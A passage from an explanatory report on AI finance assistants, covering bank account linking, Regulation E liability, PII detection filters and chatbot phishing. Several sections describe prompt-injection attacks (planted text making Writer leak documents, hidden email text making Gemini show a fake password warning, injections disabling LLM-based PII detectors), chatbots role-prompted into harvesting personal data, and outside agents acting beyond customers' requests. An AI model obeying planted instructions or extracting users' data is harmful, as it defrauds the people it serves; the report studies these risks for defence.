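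The operator therefore has to set the narrower limit itself. Plaid lets an app choose how many days of transactions to request, with a default of 90 and a maximum of 730. Claude's two years match the maximum. A long history helps answer some questions, such as whether a bill has gradually increased, but 90 days is probably enough for a monthly budget. An assistant could start there and ask for more when a question requires it.

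OpenAI lets users choose which accounts to connect, and its temporary chats don't access connected accounts. A bookkeeper who wants help with household spending can leave the business account unlinked.

### Links that nobody revokes

Wells Fargo keeps sharing data with a linked app until the customer tells the bank to stop, and its terms make the customer responsible for doing so. Few people will remember, so many links probably stay active after the customer stops using the app. Deleting the app from a phone doesn't normally revoke its access token, because the token is stored on the app operator's server.

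The stalled section 1033 rule would have required apps to get new permission every year. An operator can voluntarily adopt that limit or a shorter one. For example, it could warn the user after 60 days without a finance question and revoke the token after 90. Reconnecting takes a returning user a few minutes, and the operator stops collecting data that nobody is using. When a user asks the assistant to disconnect an account, the assistant should open the disconnect control and wait for the software to confirm that the link has ended before telling the user so.

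### Proving identity to a bank's assistant

A bank's own assistant doesn't need an aggregator, but it sometimes needs stronger proof of identity than an open session. For example, someone who picks up an unlocked phone can ask the assistant to raise a card limit. For such requests, the bank's ordinary software can check identity outside the chat, such as through an approval in the bank's app or a fingerprint scan. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) lists biometric checks, trusted devices and app-based approvals among the bank's newer security features.

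The software should then send the model only a pass or fail result. It must also enforce that result itself, because a user could type "I have been verified" and the model might treat that as true. The approval screen should name the action, for example "Raise the limit on the card ending 4417 to $5,000". If it shows only "Confirm it's you", a scammer could start a different request and persuade the customer to approve it.

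For customers who can't complete these checks, the bank could offer a separate form that takes a photo of an identity document and compares it with the customer's face. This keeps the document out of the transcript, though the bank or its vendor then holds a copy. Customers who don't have a document with them will still need the staffed phone line.

### Banks' warnings and new terms

By October 2026, large US banks had found outside AI agents in customers' accounts, sometimes doing things the customers hadn't asked for. *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that four of the banks said that month they would block agents that use a customer's log-in. The banks still allow some read-only access. Citi, for example, lets customers share limited data through certain providers (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*).

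In late October, Bank of America emailed customers to ask them not to share usernames or passwords with AI agents. It said customers who did would be responsible for "activity resulting from that access". Keverenge (2026), in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*, notes that this warning doesn't override federal protection against unauthorised transfers.

Other banks put similar warnings into their contracts. Citi changed its terms in November to treat everything an agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent, and PNC and Citizens also revised theirs, according to a Korean news report (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*). Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on 24 November, treat an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification" (quoted in Faisal, 2026,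 *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). The bank does not ban agents outright but reserves the right to block them.

The banks mainly argue that they can't tell whether an agent is following its user's instructions. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account until there are rules on who is liable. The banks also have a commercial motive. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which would cost the banks money. Colliander (2026) points out in *Bankerna* that the banks are building their own AI assistants while restricting outside ones.

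OpenAI's and Anthropic's linked-account services mostly avoid this dispute because their assistants can't move money, so they can't send it to the wrong place. OpenAI still says users are responsible for their financial decisions, and Anthropic advises them to check important figures with their bank.

Consumer groups such as the National Consumer Law Center have supported people's right to share their bank data, with strict limits on how companies reuse it. They have also argued for years that banks should cover more losses from payment fraud, because banks can spot suspicious transfers and spread the cost over many customers. That argument seems strong when a criminal hijacks an AI agent, but it is weaker when the agent misreads its user's instructions, because the AI company is better placed than the bank to prevent that mistake.

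### Who bears the loss under Regulation E

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A customer whose password is stolen can lose at most $50 to unauthorised transfers if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and generally at most $500 if they tell it later. A customer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it can lose everything taken after that period.

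These limits don't apply if the customer "furnished" an access device to the person who made the transfer. An access device is a card, code or other means of starting a transfer, and Wells Fargo's agreement includes a username and password. According to the regulation's official commentary, the customer is liable even if that person goes beyond what the customer allowed. If a customer lends a relative a debit card to withdraw $100 and the relative withdraws $500, the customer is liable for the full $500. The exception ends when the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

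The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, argues in a white paper that the same reasoning may apply to AI agents. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), a law firm's note, however, warns that banks may end up covering agents' mistakes. Regulation E requires banks to correct errors, including incorrect transfers, but a bank that followed the agent's instruction exactly can argue that it made no error.

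It is also unclear whether an AI agent is a "person" under the regulation, which defines the term as a human being or an organisation. The company that runs the agent is an organisation, so the customer has arguably furnished the password to that company. If the agent is only the customer's tool, the customer made the transfer. The customer probably bears the loss from an honest mistake either way, but other cases have different outcomes.

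| What happens | Probable result for a consumer account |
| --- | --- |
| The customer gives an agent the password, and it sends $2,000 instead of $200 | The customer bears the loss |
| The agent sends money after the customer has told the bank to stop accepting its instructions | The bank bears the loss |
| A thief steals the password from the AI company and uses it | Unauthorised, so the limits apply |
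| A fake bank chatbot tricks the customer into giving the password, and the scammer uses it | Unauthorised, so the limits apply |
| A prompt injection makes the customer's agent send money to a scammer | Unsettled |

In the last case, a bank would argue that the customer gave the agent the password and the agent made the transfer. The customer would reply that the scammer initiated it without permission. The customer's argument seems fairer, but no court appears to have decided the question.

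A bank can't change these results by contract, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers. A bank also can't increase a customer's liability for carelessness, such as writing a PIN on the card. Citi's clause on hacked agents is therefore probably unenforceable when a thief steals a password from an agent and uses it on a consumer account. The clause might still discourage customers from making a claim.

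A read-only token doesn't seem to be an access device, because nobody can start a transfer with it. A customer who links an account this way therefore keeps the normal protection, while one who shares a password may lose part of it. A user who has already given an agent a password should change it and notify the bank, since notifying only the AI company doesn't end the exception.

Business customers have less protection. Regulation E doesn't cover their accounts. Under the state commercial law that Goodwin describes, an unauthorised payment order can still bind the customer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. A small business should therefore be especially reluctant to give an agent its log-in.

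PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported in December that the state was examining whether major banks' new terms unfairly shifted losses to customers who give AI agents access to their accounts.

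## Detecting and removing identifiers that users type anyway

Even if an assistant never asks for an identifier and sends users to their bank's page to sign in, some users will still type a Social Security number into the chat. Zaman and Garimella found an identifier or credential in about one message in 75. An operator can catch many of them with a filter, software that searches text for identifiers and redacts them. Filters range from simple pattern matching, which costs almost nothing to run, to large language models.

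### Patterns and checksums

A pattern describes the shape of text to look for, such as three digits, a hyphen, two digits, another hyphen and four digits. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven patterns and a search for the applicant's own name on 100 made-up resumes. This took about 0.2 milliseconds per resume and caught every phone number, email address and date of birth. It missed all 100 names of references, because a stranger's name has no fixed shape.

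The pattern for Social Security numbers requires hyphens, so it would miss "123456789". A pattern that accepts any nine digits would catch that number but would also flag many harmless ones.

Card numbers are easier because they contain a checksum. Card issuers choose the last digit so that the whole number passes a calculation called the Luhn check. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that programmers use for testing, it works like this:

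1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. This turns the 4 into 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s.
2. If any doubled digit is now above 9, subtract 9 from it. None is here.
3. Add up all the digits. The doubled ones come to 8 + 14 = 22, and the eight remaining 1s bring the total to 30.
4. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10, so this one does.

One random number in ten passes the Luhn check, so the check removes about 90% of false alarms. It also rejects any card number with a single mistyped digit, so a filter that relied on it would let the other 15 digits of a 16-digit card number through.

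Social Security numbers have nine digits and no check digit. The government never issues numbers that begin with 000, 666 or 9, have 00 as the fourth and fifth digits, or end in 0000, but these rules exclude only about 11% of nine-digit numbers. Bank routing numbers, employers' tax numbers and ZIP+4 codes also have nine digits, and all of these can come up in financial conversations.

The words around a number are often the best evidence of whether it is sensitive. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a detector built at Cisco whose rules are to ignore 4111 1111 1111 1111 when it is labeled as an order number, and to flag anything labeled as a card number, even if it fails the Luhn check. In a chat, those words may be in the assistant's previous message. If a user answers a question with only nine digits, the filter needs the question as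 input too.

### Trained entity recognisers

An entity recogniser is a fairly small model trained to label words as names, addresses, account numbers and so on. Presidio, a free toolkit that Microsoft originally developed, combines a recogniser with pattern matching and covers 18 types of data, according to *PIIBench* (2026).

When Yashwant and colleagues added a recogniser to their patterns, they caught all 900 items they scored, including the references' names. Presidio took about 38 milliseconds per resume and their fastest combination took 13 milliseconds, while a typical call to a large language model took about nine seconds, so speed is a poor reason to skip this step. The perfect score is less informative because the resumes shared one layout and only five reference names, and the test didn't score Social Security numbers.

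Newer recognisers make more use of context. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which anyone can download, is small enough to run in a web browser. Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking* is a similar model designed for conversations.

### Language models as detectors

An operator can also ask a general language model to list the personal data in a message. *Disclose with Care* (2026), a paper on interview chatbots, does this with a prompt that names the categories to look for, such as Social Security and passport numbers. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures* that language models extracted personal details from profiles better than pattern matching, keyword searches or entity recognisers.

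The gap between Presidio and language models is widest for data that doesn't appear in a standard form. In *REDACT* (2026), Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, while GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Presidio found only 2% of partial mentions and 7% of disguised ones. Today's leading models are stronger than both language models tested and would probably do better.

Using a language model this way has two drawbacks besides cost. If another company runs the model, the operator has to send it the identifier to detect it, so the detector should run on the operator's own machines. Prompt injection can also stop the model from detecting identifiers. Liu, Jia and colleagues showed that instructions planted in a profile could stop even strong models from extracting its data. They meant this as a defense against scammers, but the same trick would work against a filter.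 A sensible compromise is to run a small detector on every message and send only the doubtful cases to a larger model.

### Why half the alarms can be false

Recall is the share of real identifiers that a filter finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. A filter with a low false-alarm rate can still have poor precision, because most messages are harmless.

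Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 messages and 1% of them contain an identifier. The filter has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate.

| | Contains an identifier | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 9,500 | 9,900 | 19,400 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 980,100 | 980,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 49% of the alarms are real, and 500 messages with identifiers still get through. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave 990 false alarms and raise precision to 91%. If instead only one message in 1,000 contained an identifier, as might happen with an assistant that never asks for them, precision would fall to about 9%, even though the filter's detection and false-alarm rates would be unchanged.

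For this reason, precision measured on a test set full of identifiers is a poor guide to precision in ordinary use. To address this, Hsu and Berlin set each detector's sensitivity using 100,000 real chatbot conversations, allowing each type of identifier to cause false alarms in at most 0.1% of them. Their detector looks for 12 types, so false alarms could still occur in up to 1.2% of conversations.

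### Measured accuracy

No public evaluation seems to cover real conversations with a bank's assistant. The closest ones use synthetic financial documents, tutoring chats full of numbers, or general text.

OpenAI (2026) reports 94% precision and 98% recall for Privacy Filter on a large synthetic test set in its model card. Uppala (2026) tested the model independently in *OpenAI Privacy Filter* and got much lower figures on financial text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) and *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested Presidio.

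| Text | Detector | Precision | Recall | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General synthetic text | Privacy Filter | 94% | 98% | OpenAI |
| Synthetic financial documents | Privacy Filter | 64% | 49% | Uppala |
| Math tutoring chats | Presidio | 25% | 75% | *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* |
| Text unlike the familiar test set | Presidio | 74% | 78% | *Mind the Gap* |
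| Text unlike the familiar test set | A Qwen language model | 92% | 79% | *Mind the Gap* |

These figures cover all personal data, including names and addresses, so they don't show how often a filter misses a Social Security number. In *Mind the Gap*, Presidio found every Social Security number in both familiar and unfamiliar text. The tutoring result is probably the better warning for finance, because Presidio flagged ordinary math as identifiers and three quarters of its alarms were false.

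Strict scoring partly explains Uppala's result, since a detector got credit only for marking exactly the right characters. Uppala blames the low recall on details such as employers' names. But Privacy Filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.39 for account numbers in these documents, compared with 0.80 for people's names, so account numbers were also part of the problem. Privacy Filter scored 0.55 overall, above Presidio's 0.39 and slightly below GPT-4o's 0.58.

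A detector's measured accuracy can depend as much on the test set's labels as on the detector. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel two public test sets because many of the labelled identifiers in one of them appeared without context showing what they were. For example, the original labels counted the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number. On that set, the same output from their detector counted as finding 92% of Social Security numbers under the new labels and 24% under the old ones. A rival model from NVIDIA scored 49% and 13%. Cisco both built the detector and wrote the labelling rules, so some caution is reasonable, although two other language models agreed with the new labels in about 70% of the disputed cases they checked. On the other test set, both detectors found at least 97% of Social Security numbers under either set of labels.

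An operator can improve these results by training a detector on its own kind of text. In Uppala's test, a general-purpose recogniser reached an F1 score of 0.68 after training on 500 labelled financial examples and 0.73 after training on 1,000, although the scoring may have been more lenient for that model. The examples should contain made-up identifiers, because real ones could also leak from the training set.

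### What filters miss

#### Unusual formats and passwords

OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on personal data written in unusual formats. Recall was 67% when digits were spelled out as words and 63% when there were odd spaces between characters. Software can correct some of this before the filter runs by turning number words into digits and removing the extra spaces.

Passwords are harder to detect than account numbers because they can look like anything. When the words just before the data identified it, Privacy Filter found every account number but only 71% of passwords and other secrets. Without such words, it found 80% of account numbers and 36% of secrets. A one-time code is a few digits, so a filter may not be able to tell it from a dollar amount. Because filters can miss credentials, it is especially important that the assistant never asks for them.

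#### Numbers split over several messages

A user might type "123-45" in one message and "6789" in the next. A filter that checks each message separately would miss the Social Security number, but the model receives both parts in its context window. Nobody appears to have published data on how often this happens. The obvious remedy is to run the filter on the last few messages joined into one text, both with and without the assistant's replies in between.

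Ordinary facts can also add up to an identity. Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, gives the example of someone who tells a banking assistant their name, city, employer and income over several messages. CAMP keeps a list of the types of data mentioned so far and computes a risk score:

score = sum of *w* × (1 + *α* × *d*)

Here *w* is the weight of each type of data, *d* is the number of other types already mentioned, and *α* sets how much combinations raise the score. The weights are 0.6 for a name, 0.5 for a city, 0.3 for an employer and 0.6 for a salary. If *α* is 0.1, the score rises from 0.6 for the name alone to 1.21 when the city is added, 1.68 with the employer too and 2.6 with all four. Once the score passes a chosen limit, such as 2.0, CAMP replaces the real details with invented ones throughout the conversation.

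Panjwani tested CAMP on only four synthetic conversations. Its serious flaw for finance is that it replaces a salary with a random figure in a realistic range, which would make any advice on what the user can afford wrong. An operator could keep the salary and replace only the name and employer, which rarely affect the answer.

#### Speech, images and other languages

Speech recognition can change how numbers are written. In *DialogPII*, Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026) turned synthetic conversations, including insurance and customer support calls, into speech and back into text. In one transcript, a passport number became a string of words beginning "one nine fr one two three". The F1 score for detecting identifiers, averaged across 11 languages, fell from 0.89 on the written conversations to 0.86 on the transcripts. It was about 0.73 on ten real phone calls between friends and relatives.

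A text filter can't read a photo of a tax form or a screenshot of a banking app, so the operator has to extract the text first and run the filter on that. The operator must also keep the original image from the model, or cover any identifiers in it, because many models can read images directly.

The words around an identifier change from one language to another, even though the digits usually look the same. Hsu and Berlin's detector found all the card, Social Security and tax numbers in English examples that both sets of labels accepted, but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu. Privacy Filter's recall was 96% in English and between 71% and 82% in 11 other languages when identifying words came first. A US bank with many Spanish-speaking customers should test its filter separately in Spanish.

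### Where the filter stands

The same filter protects against different things depending on where the operator puts it.

| Position | Keeps the identifier from | Doesn't keep it from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the user's app, before sending | The operator, the model provider, logs and training data | Scripts on the page that read the text box |
| On the operator's server, before the model | The model, its provider and any log written afterwards | The operator's server, and any log written earlier |
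| Before the log | Staff who read transcripts, and thieves who steal them | The model and its provider |
| Before training | Future models | Everyone who handled the original conversation |

A filter in the app gives the most protection and lets the user correct its mistakes, for example by confirming that a flagged number is an order number. But the operator can't rely on it alone, because some users will have an old version of the app, and documents and bank data may never pass through the filter.

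The filter that runs before the model is therefore the most important one. It should check uploaded files and tool results as well as typed messages.

The filter that runs before a conversation is logged should also search the model's replies, in case the model has repeated an identifier from the conversation. This filter can be more sensitive than the one that screens the model's input, because a false alarm in the log only makes the transcript a little harder to read, while one in the input may remove a figure needed for the answer.

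Two filters are likely to miss the same spelled-out digits and blurry photos, so adding a second one helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two filters that each missed 5% of identifiers would together miss 0.25%, or 25 of the 10,000 in the example.

Filtering chats before training mainly guards against the model memorising sensitive data. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says the company filters or obfuscates sensitive data in the consumer chats that users allow it to train on. The same page advises users to be careful about sharing Social Security numbers, card numbers and passwords, which is sensible because no filter catches everything.

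### Placeholders that keep the conversation usable

If a filter simply deletes account numbers, the model may lose track of which account is which. A reversible placeholder avoids this. Suppose a user types two full account numbers, says that one account holds $4,200 and the other $900, and asks which to use for a $1,000 card payment. The software then does the following:

1. It replaces the numbers with "ACCOUNT_1" and "ACCOUNT_2" and stores the real ones in a lookup table outside the model.
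2. It sends the model the edited message. The model can still compare the balances and recommend ACCOUNT_1.
3. Before showing the reply, it replaces "ACCOUNT_1" with something the user will recognise, such as "the account ending 6789".

Each number has to keep the same placeholder throughout the conversation, so the software should ignore spaces and hyphens when comparing numbers. Otherwise, it might treat one account as two. Yashwant and colleagues' system has a similar problem with names, giving "Andre Kowalczyk" and "Andre" different placeholders when both refer to the same person.

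The lookup table contains real identifiers, so it needs protection too. CAMP keeps it in memory and discards it when the session ends. The software should also restore real numbers only in text shown to the user. If it also restored them in emails or web requests, a prompt injection could make the model send "ACCOUNT_1" to an attacker, and the software would replace the placeholder with the real number.

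*SurrogateShield* (2026) replaces personal data with realistic substitutes instead of placeholders, then restores the originals in the reply. In a test of 1,124 queries, no listed personal data reached the model and no substitute remained in a reply. Natural-looking text may be easier for a model to work with, but it also makes mistakes harder to notice. A user would recognize "ACCOUNT_1" in a reply as an error but might use a wrong but plausible account number and send a payment to a stranger.

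Social Security numbers don't need a reversible placeholder in most financial conversations, because the model has no use for them and the user doesn't need to see them again. CAMP always replaces them with a fixed "[BLOCKED]" label. It does the same with bank account numbers, which is safer but makes questions about two accounts harder to answer. The label still shows that the user typed something sensitive, so the assistant can say the number wasn't needed.

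### ChatGPT's Tax Checkup

Tax Checkup, the tax-planning feature in ChatGPT's finance service, is one of the few consumer products with a publicly documented filter that runs before data reaches the model. According to OpenAI, when a user uploads a tax document during a checkup, ChatGPT extracts information from it and "aims to remove" Social Security numbers before passing that information to the model. The model does not receive the document itself, which ChatGPT stores with an extra layer of encryption.

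Tax forms are well suited to filtering because they have a standard layout. A W-2, the form on which employers report wages, has a labelled box for the Social Security number. Software can copy only the boxes it needs, such as wages and tax withheld. This is more reliable than searching free text for nine digits, although OpenAI doesn't explain exactly how its system works or say how often it misses a number.

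The protection explicitly excludes files the user uploaded before starting the checkup or in another conversation, and the model may still receive a Social Security number from those files, Gmail or a web browser. A user who uploads a W-2 to an ordinary chat before starting a checkup has already exposed the number. OpenAI describes the protection only for uploads, so it may not cover a number typed into the chat. The description also mentions only Social Security numbers, although a tax return may include the bank account number for a refund.

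The stored document and the information the model receives are separate copies, so ChatGPT keeps the tax estimate after the user deletes the document.

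## Phishing by chatbots that ask for credentials

Some chatbots ask for the very passwords and one-time codes that filters often miss. Phishing means tricking people into handing over credentials or other sensitive data by posing as someone they trust, and a chatbot can play a part in three ways:

- Someone builds a chatbot to collect personal data while it appears to offer ordinary help.
- A scammer makes a fake copy of a bank's assistant.
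- A genuine assistant goes wrong, either because a prompt injection makes it ask for a password or because it mistakenly gives the user the address of a false sign-in page.

Besides fixing its own assistant, a bank needs defenses that work when a customer is talking to a scammer's chatbot, which the bank can't fix.

### A trial of chatbots built to collect data

The best evidence on purpose-built chatbots comes from the randomised trial in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, which researchers in London and Valencia presented in August 2025. They analysed data from 502 paid participants, each assigned to one of 12 chatbots. The chatbots paired each of four designs with each of three freely downloadable models: a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3, and a small model from Mistral. Participants could talk about anything. They learned only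 afterwards that the study was about disclosure, and could then withdraw their data.

Another model counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories. Its results agreed closely with a researcher's coding of 60 conversations. Participants also rated the chatbot on privacy risk, trust and the relevance of its questions.

| Design | Instructions to the model | Personal data obtained | Participants' reactions |
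| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | Chat normally | Almost none in most conversations | Low perceived risk |
| Direct | Ask openly for personal data in every exchange | Most, level with user-benefit | High perceived risk; discomfort in 34% of conversations |
| User-benefit | Answer the request, then ask for personal data | Most, level with direct | High perceived risk; discomfort in 19% of conversations |
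| Reciprocal | Do the same, but also offer sympathy, tell short stories about other people and promise confidentiality | Less than direct or user-benefit, more than benign | Lowest perceived risk of the malicious designs; no reported discomfort |

The direct and user-benefit designs probably did equally well because they behaved alike. In 54% of its conversations, the direct chatbot also dealt with the user's request before asking for data, although its instructions didn't mention this.

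The large Llama model obtained more data than the two small ones. It tended to ask several questions at once, which some participants found overwhelming, but they didn't rate it as riskier. Today's leading models are far more capable than all three, so a scammer could probably obtain more data now.

The researchers also gave 50 other people a form that invited them to share personal details for a more personalised chat. Only 12 filled in any of it, and the three who completed every field all gave false information. More than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed something. In the two groups the researchers examined most closely, participants answered 84% and 88% of the chatbot's personal questions. The form asked for everything at once, before the person had received any help, so timing may explain part of the difference.

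Building such a chatbot took little skill. All three models refused a plain instruction to collect personal data but complied when a system prompt gave them a role to play. GPT-4o responded similarly when given the same prompts and made-up user messages. Several platforms let anyone publish a chatbot with just a system prompt, and OpenAI's store alone held more than three million chatbots.

#### The figure of 12.5 times

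King's College London's press release *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) states that malicious chatbots can get users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. The paper on the trial doesn't contain this number, and the release doesn't explain it. It is probably the ratio between the most successful malicious chatbot and a benign one.

A ratio like this is unstable because people told the benign chatbots so little. If a malicious chatbot collected 25 details and a benign one collected two, the ratio would be 12.5, but it would fall to about eight if the benign one collected three. The finding that malicious chatbots collect more is solid, but the ratio is not a good estimate of how much more.

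#### Which design worked best

The press release calls the reciprocal design the most effective, although it collected fewer details than the other two malicious designs. The researchers preferred it because people trusted it about as much as the benign chatbot and gave it more truthful answers. They checked some participants' statements against the recruitment site's records and found that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot, four to a reciprocal one and three to a benign one.

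The reciprocal design is probably the most worrying for finance, because a scammer can get into a bank account with one correct password and doesn't need a long list of doubtful facts. Someone anxious about debt might also welcome sympathy more than someone asking for a reading list would. But a few participants thought the chatbot's stories about other people were fake, and one told the chatbot that it was "just an AI" and didn't need the information.

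#### What the trial leaves open about passwords

The trial doesn't show how many people would give a chatbot a password or an account number. Participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their income or health. The categories included Social Security and credit card numbers, but the paper doesn't report how many people gave them.

The trial's chatbots also didn't pose as banks, and no participant needed to get into an account. People who told a chatbot their age and job might still refuse to give it a password. But customers expect a bank to check who they are, so a fake bank assistant has an excuse for asking that the trial's chatbots lacked. The results could therefore overstate or understate how readily people would give up credentials.

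### Fake copies of assistants

A scammer can set up a fake bank assistant with only a chat box and a web page that looks like the bank's. This violates the federal ban on pretexting, but the ban doesn't help a customer who can't tell the fake assistant from the real one.

In 2022 the security firm Trustwave described an early example, a phishing site that posed as DHL and led visitors through a chat about a parcel before asking for card details and a one-time code. The "chatbot" offered only fixed replies, but a language model could now answer a suspicious customer's questions in the customer's own language.

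Scammers also imitate the AI companies. Fadilpašić (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude imitated in fake ads that steal credentials*, reported in October on a campaign that used the three assistants' names to steal passwords and one-time codes. The scammers targeted advertisers' accounts rather than bank accounts, but ChatGPT and Claude now link to bank accounts, so a fake version of either could plausibly ask a visitor to "reconnect" a bank.

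No public report seems to document a fake copy of a bank's AI assistant stealing customers' credentials. Such copies may be rare, or banks may record these losses as ordinary phishing.

### Requests planted in a genuine assistant

A prompt injection can make a genuine assistant act against its user's interests. *Data Exfiltration Using Indirect Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2023) describes an early demonstration on Writer, an AI writing tool. If a user added an attacker's web page as a source, text on the page could make the assistant send the user's private documents to the attacker. The researchers warned that the assistant might also persuade the user to reveal more.

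A later demonstration came closer to ordinary phishing. In July 2025, Mozilla's AI bug bounty program, 0DIN, showed that hidden text in an email could make Google's Gemini add a false security warning to its summary. The warning said the user's password had been compromised and gave a phone number to call.

These were tests by researchers, and no theft of bank credentials by this route appears to have been publicly reported. But a planted request would be hard to recognise, because the user is signed in to the right website and talking to an assistant that has been reliable before. Checking the web address doesn't help.

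An attacker who gets an assistant to ask for a password still has to receive it. If the assistant can't browse, send email or display outside links, a password typed into the chat stays in the transcript and its copies. That is still a leak, but it doesn't give the attacker access to the account. If the reply contains the attacker's phone number, however, the user may call and give the password to the attacker directly. Operators should treat unfamiliar phone numbers in replies as seriously as unfamiliar links.

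### Wrong sign-in addresses

An assistant can also send users to a false sign-in page even if no one has attacked the assistant. A model that answers from memory may invent a plausible address, such as the bank's name followed by "login". A model that searches the web is less likely to invent an address, but it may link to a scammer's page from the results.

#### Invented addresses

*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a 2025 test by Netcraft, a company that finds and takes down phishing sites. Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, using everyday requests such as one from a user who had lost a bookmark. The models gave 97 different domains. Of these, 64 belonged to the correct brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or empty, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

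Netcraft's 34% is a share of distinct domains, not of answers, so it doesn't show that more than one in three users could end up at a site the brand doesn't own, as Netcraft concluded. If a model gave the right address 99 times and a wrong one once, half of its distinct domains would be wrong but only 1% of its answers. The test also found empty addresses that a scammer could register, not working phishing pages. Smaller institutions such as credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global brands, because training data probably contains less text about them.

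Scammers register web addresses that AI models invent. *Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 study by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, put 685,339 questions about 913 brands to two small models from 2025. The models produced 2.1 million addresses, of which 13,229 were confirmed as malicious. About 250,000 invented domains were still unregistered. The study used questions written to provoke errors, so its figures don't show how often ordinary users get a bad address.

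The study also found that the models often invented the same addresses, which lets both scammers and banks predict them. Unit 42 identified some domains 18 to 51 days before attackers registered them. According to SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026), one of these domains resembled a bank's. New domains are useful to scammers because they have no history of abuse, so the blocklists that browsers and security software use don't include them yet.

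#### Malicious pages from search

Netcraft observed a real case in which someone asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login address. The top link was an imitation of the bank's page, hosted on Google Sites, a free website builder. The real site appeared further down.

Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* gives the best figure for such links, from a later test. The company asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retailers. Of the 2,905 answers, which contained 20,706 links, 1.7% (about 50) included malicious links. At that rate, a million such questions would produce 17,000 answers with a malicious link. The answers averaged about seven links each, so many users would presumably click on a safe one.

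Some scammers now write pages to appear in AI answers, which is called generative engine optimisation. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры взломали ИИ-поиск*, reported in August that this practice doubles a phishing page's chances of appearing in ChatGPT's answers. In September, ESET New Zealand's *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (2026) listed imitation login pages among the unsafe sites that ChatGPT had linked to over the previous 30 days. ESET sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the warning.

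Shopping questions appear to be riskier. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study in which the company Podqi asked three assistants about 151 brands. Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned the user against it.

| Test | Questions | Result | What the percentage counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
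| Netcraft, 2025 | Where to log in to 50 brands | 34% | Distinct domains the brand didn't own |
| Netcraft, later test | Login pages of large banks and retailers | 1.7% | Answers with a malicious link |
| Unit 42 | Questions about 913 brands, written to provoke errors | 0.6% | Addresses confirmed as malicious |
| Podqi, reported by Landymore | Where to shop for 151 brands | Perplexity 15%, ChatGPT 8%, Gemini 4% | Answers showing a risky shop |

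The tests count different things, so the fall from 34% to 1.7% doesn't show that assistants have improved. For bank customers, the 1.7% is the most useful figure, but it covers only large institutions. The rate for small credit unions may well be higher.

### Why genuine assistants should never ask

If genuine assistants never ask for credentials in a chat, customers can treat any such request as a scam, however convincing the website looks. Every genuine assistant that does ask makes this rule less useful.

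Suppose a bank's assistant has a million conversations a month, and scammers' imitations of it ask 1,000 customers for a password in the same month. If the real assistant never asks for passwords, all 1,000 requests are fraudulent. If it asks in 1% of its conversations, customers see 11,000 requests, of which about 9% are fraudulent. A customer who refused every request would usually be refusing the real bank, and would soon learn to comply.

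When one company asks customers for credentials, the damage extends to other companies, because few customers keep track of which companies ask for what. People learn that such requests are normal when an account-linking window takes a bank password or a browser agent asks for one. Keverenge reported that Bank of America emailed customers asking them not to give passwords to AI agents. Whatever the bank's other motives, that email supports the rule against sharing credentials, while phone staff undermine the rule when they ask callers to read out a one-time code.

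An operator should tell customers "Never type a password, PIN or one-time code into a chat", because that tells them what to do whoever is asking. The promise "Our assistant will never ask for your password" only helps customers who remember it when a convincing copy of the assistant does ask. The operator should apply the same rule to its own assistant without exceptions, including for customers who are locked out.

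Neither version of the rule protects a customer if an assistant sends them to a fake sign-in page. The page looks like the proper place to enter a password, so the customer seems to be following the rule by typing it there.

### How well people follow such rules

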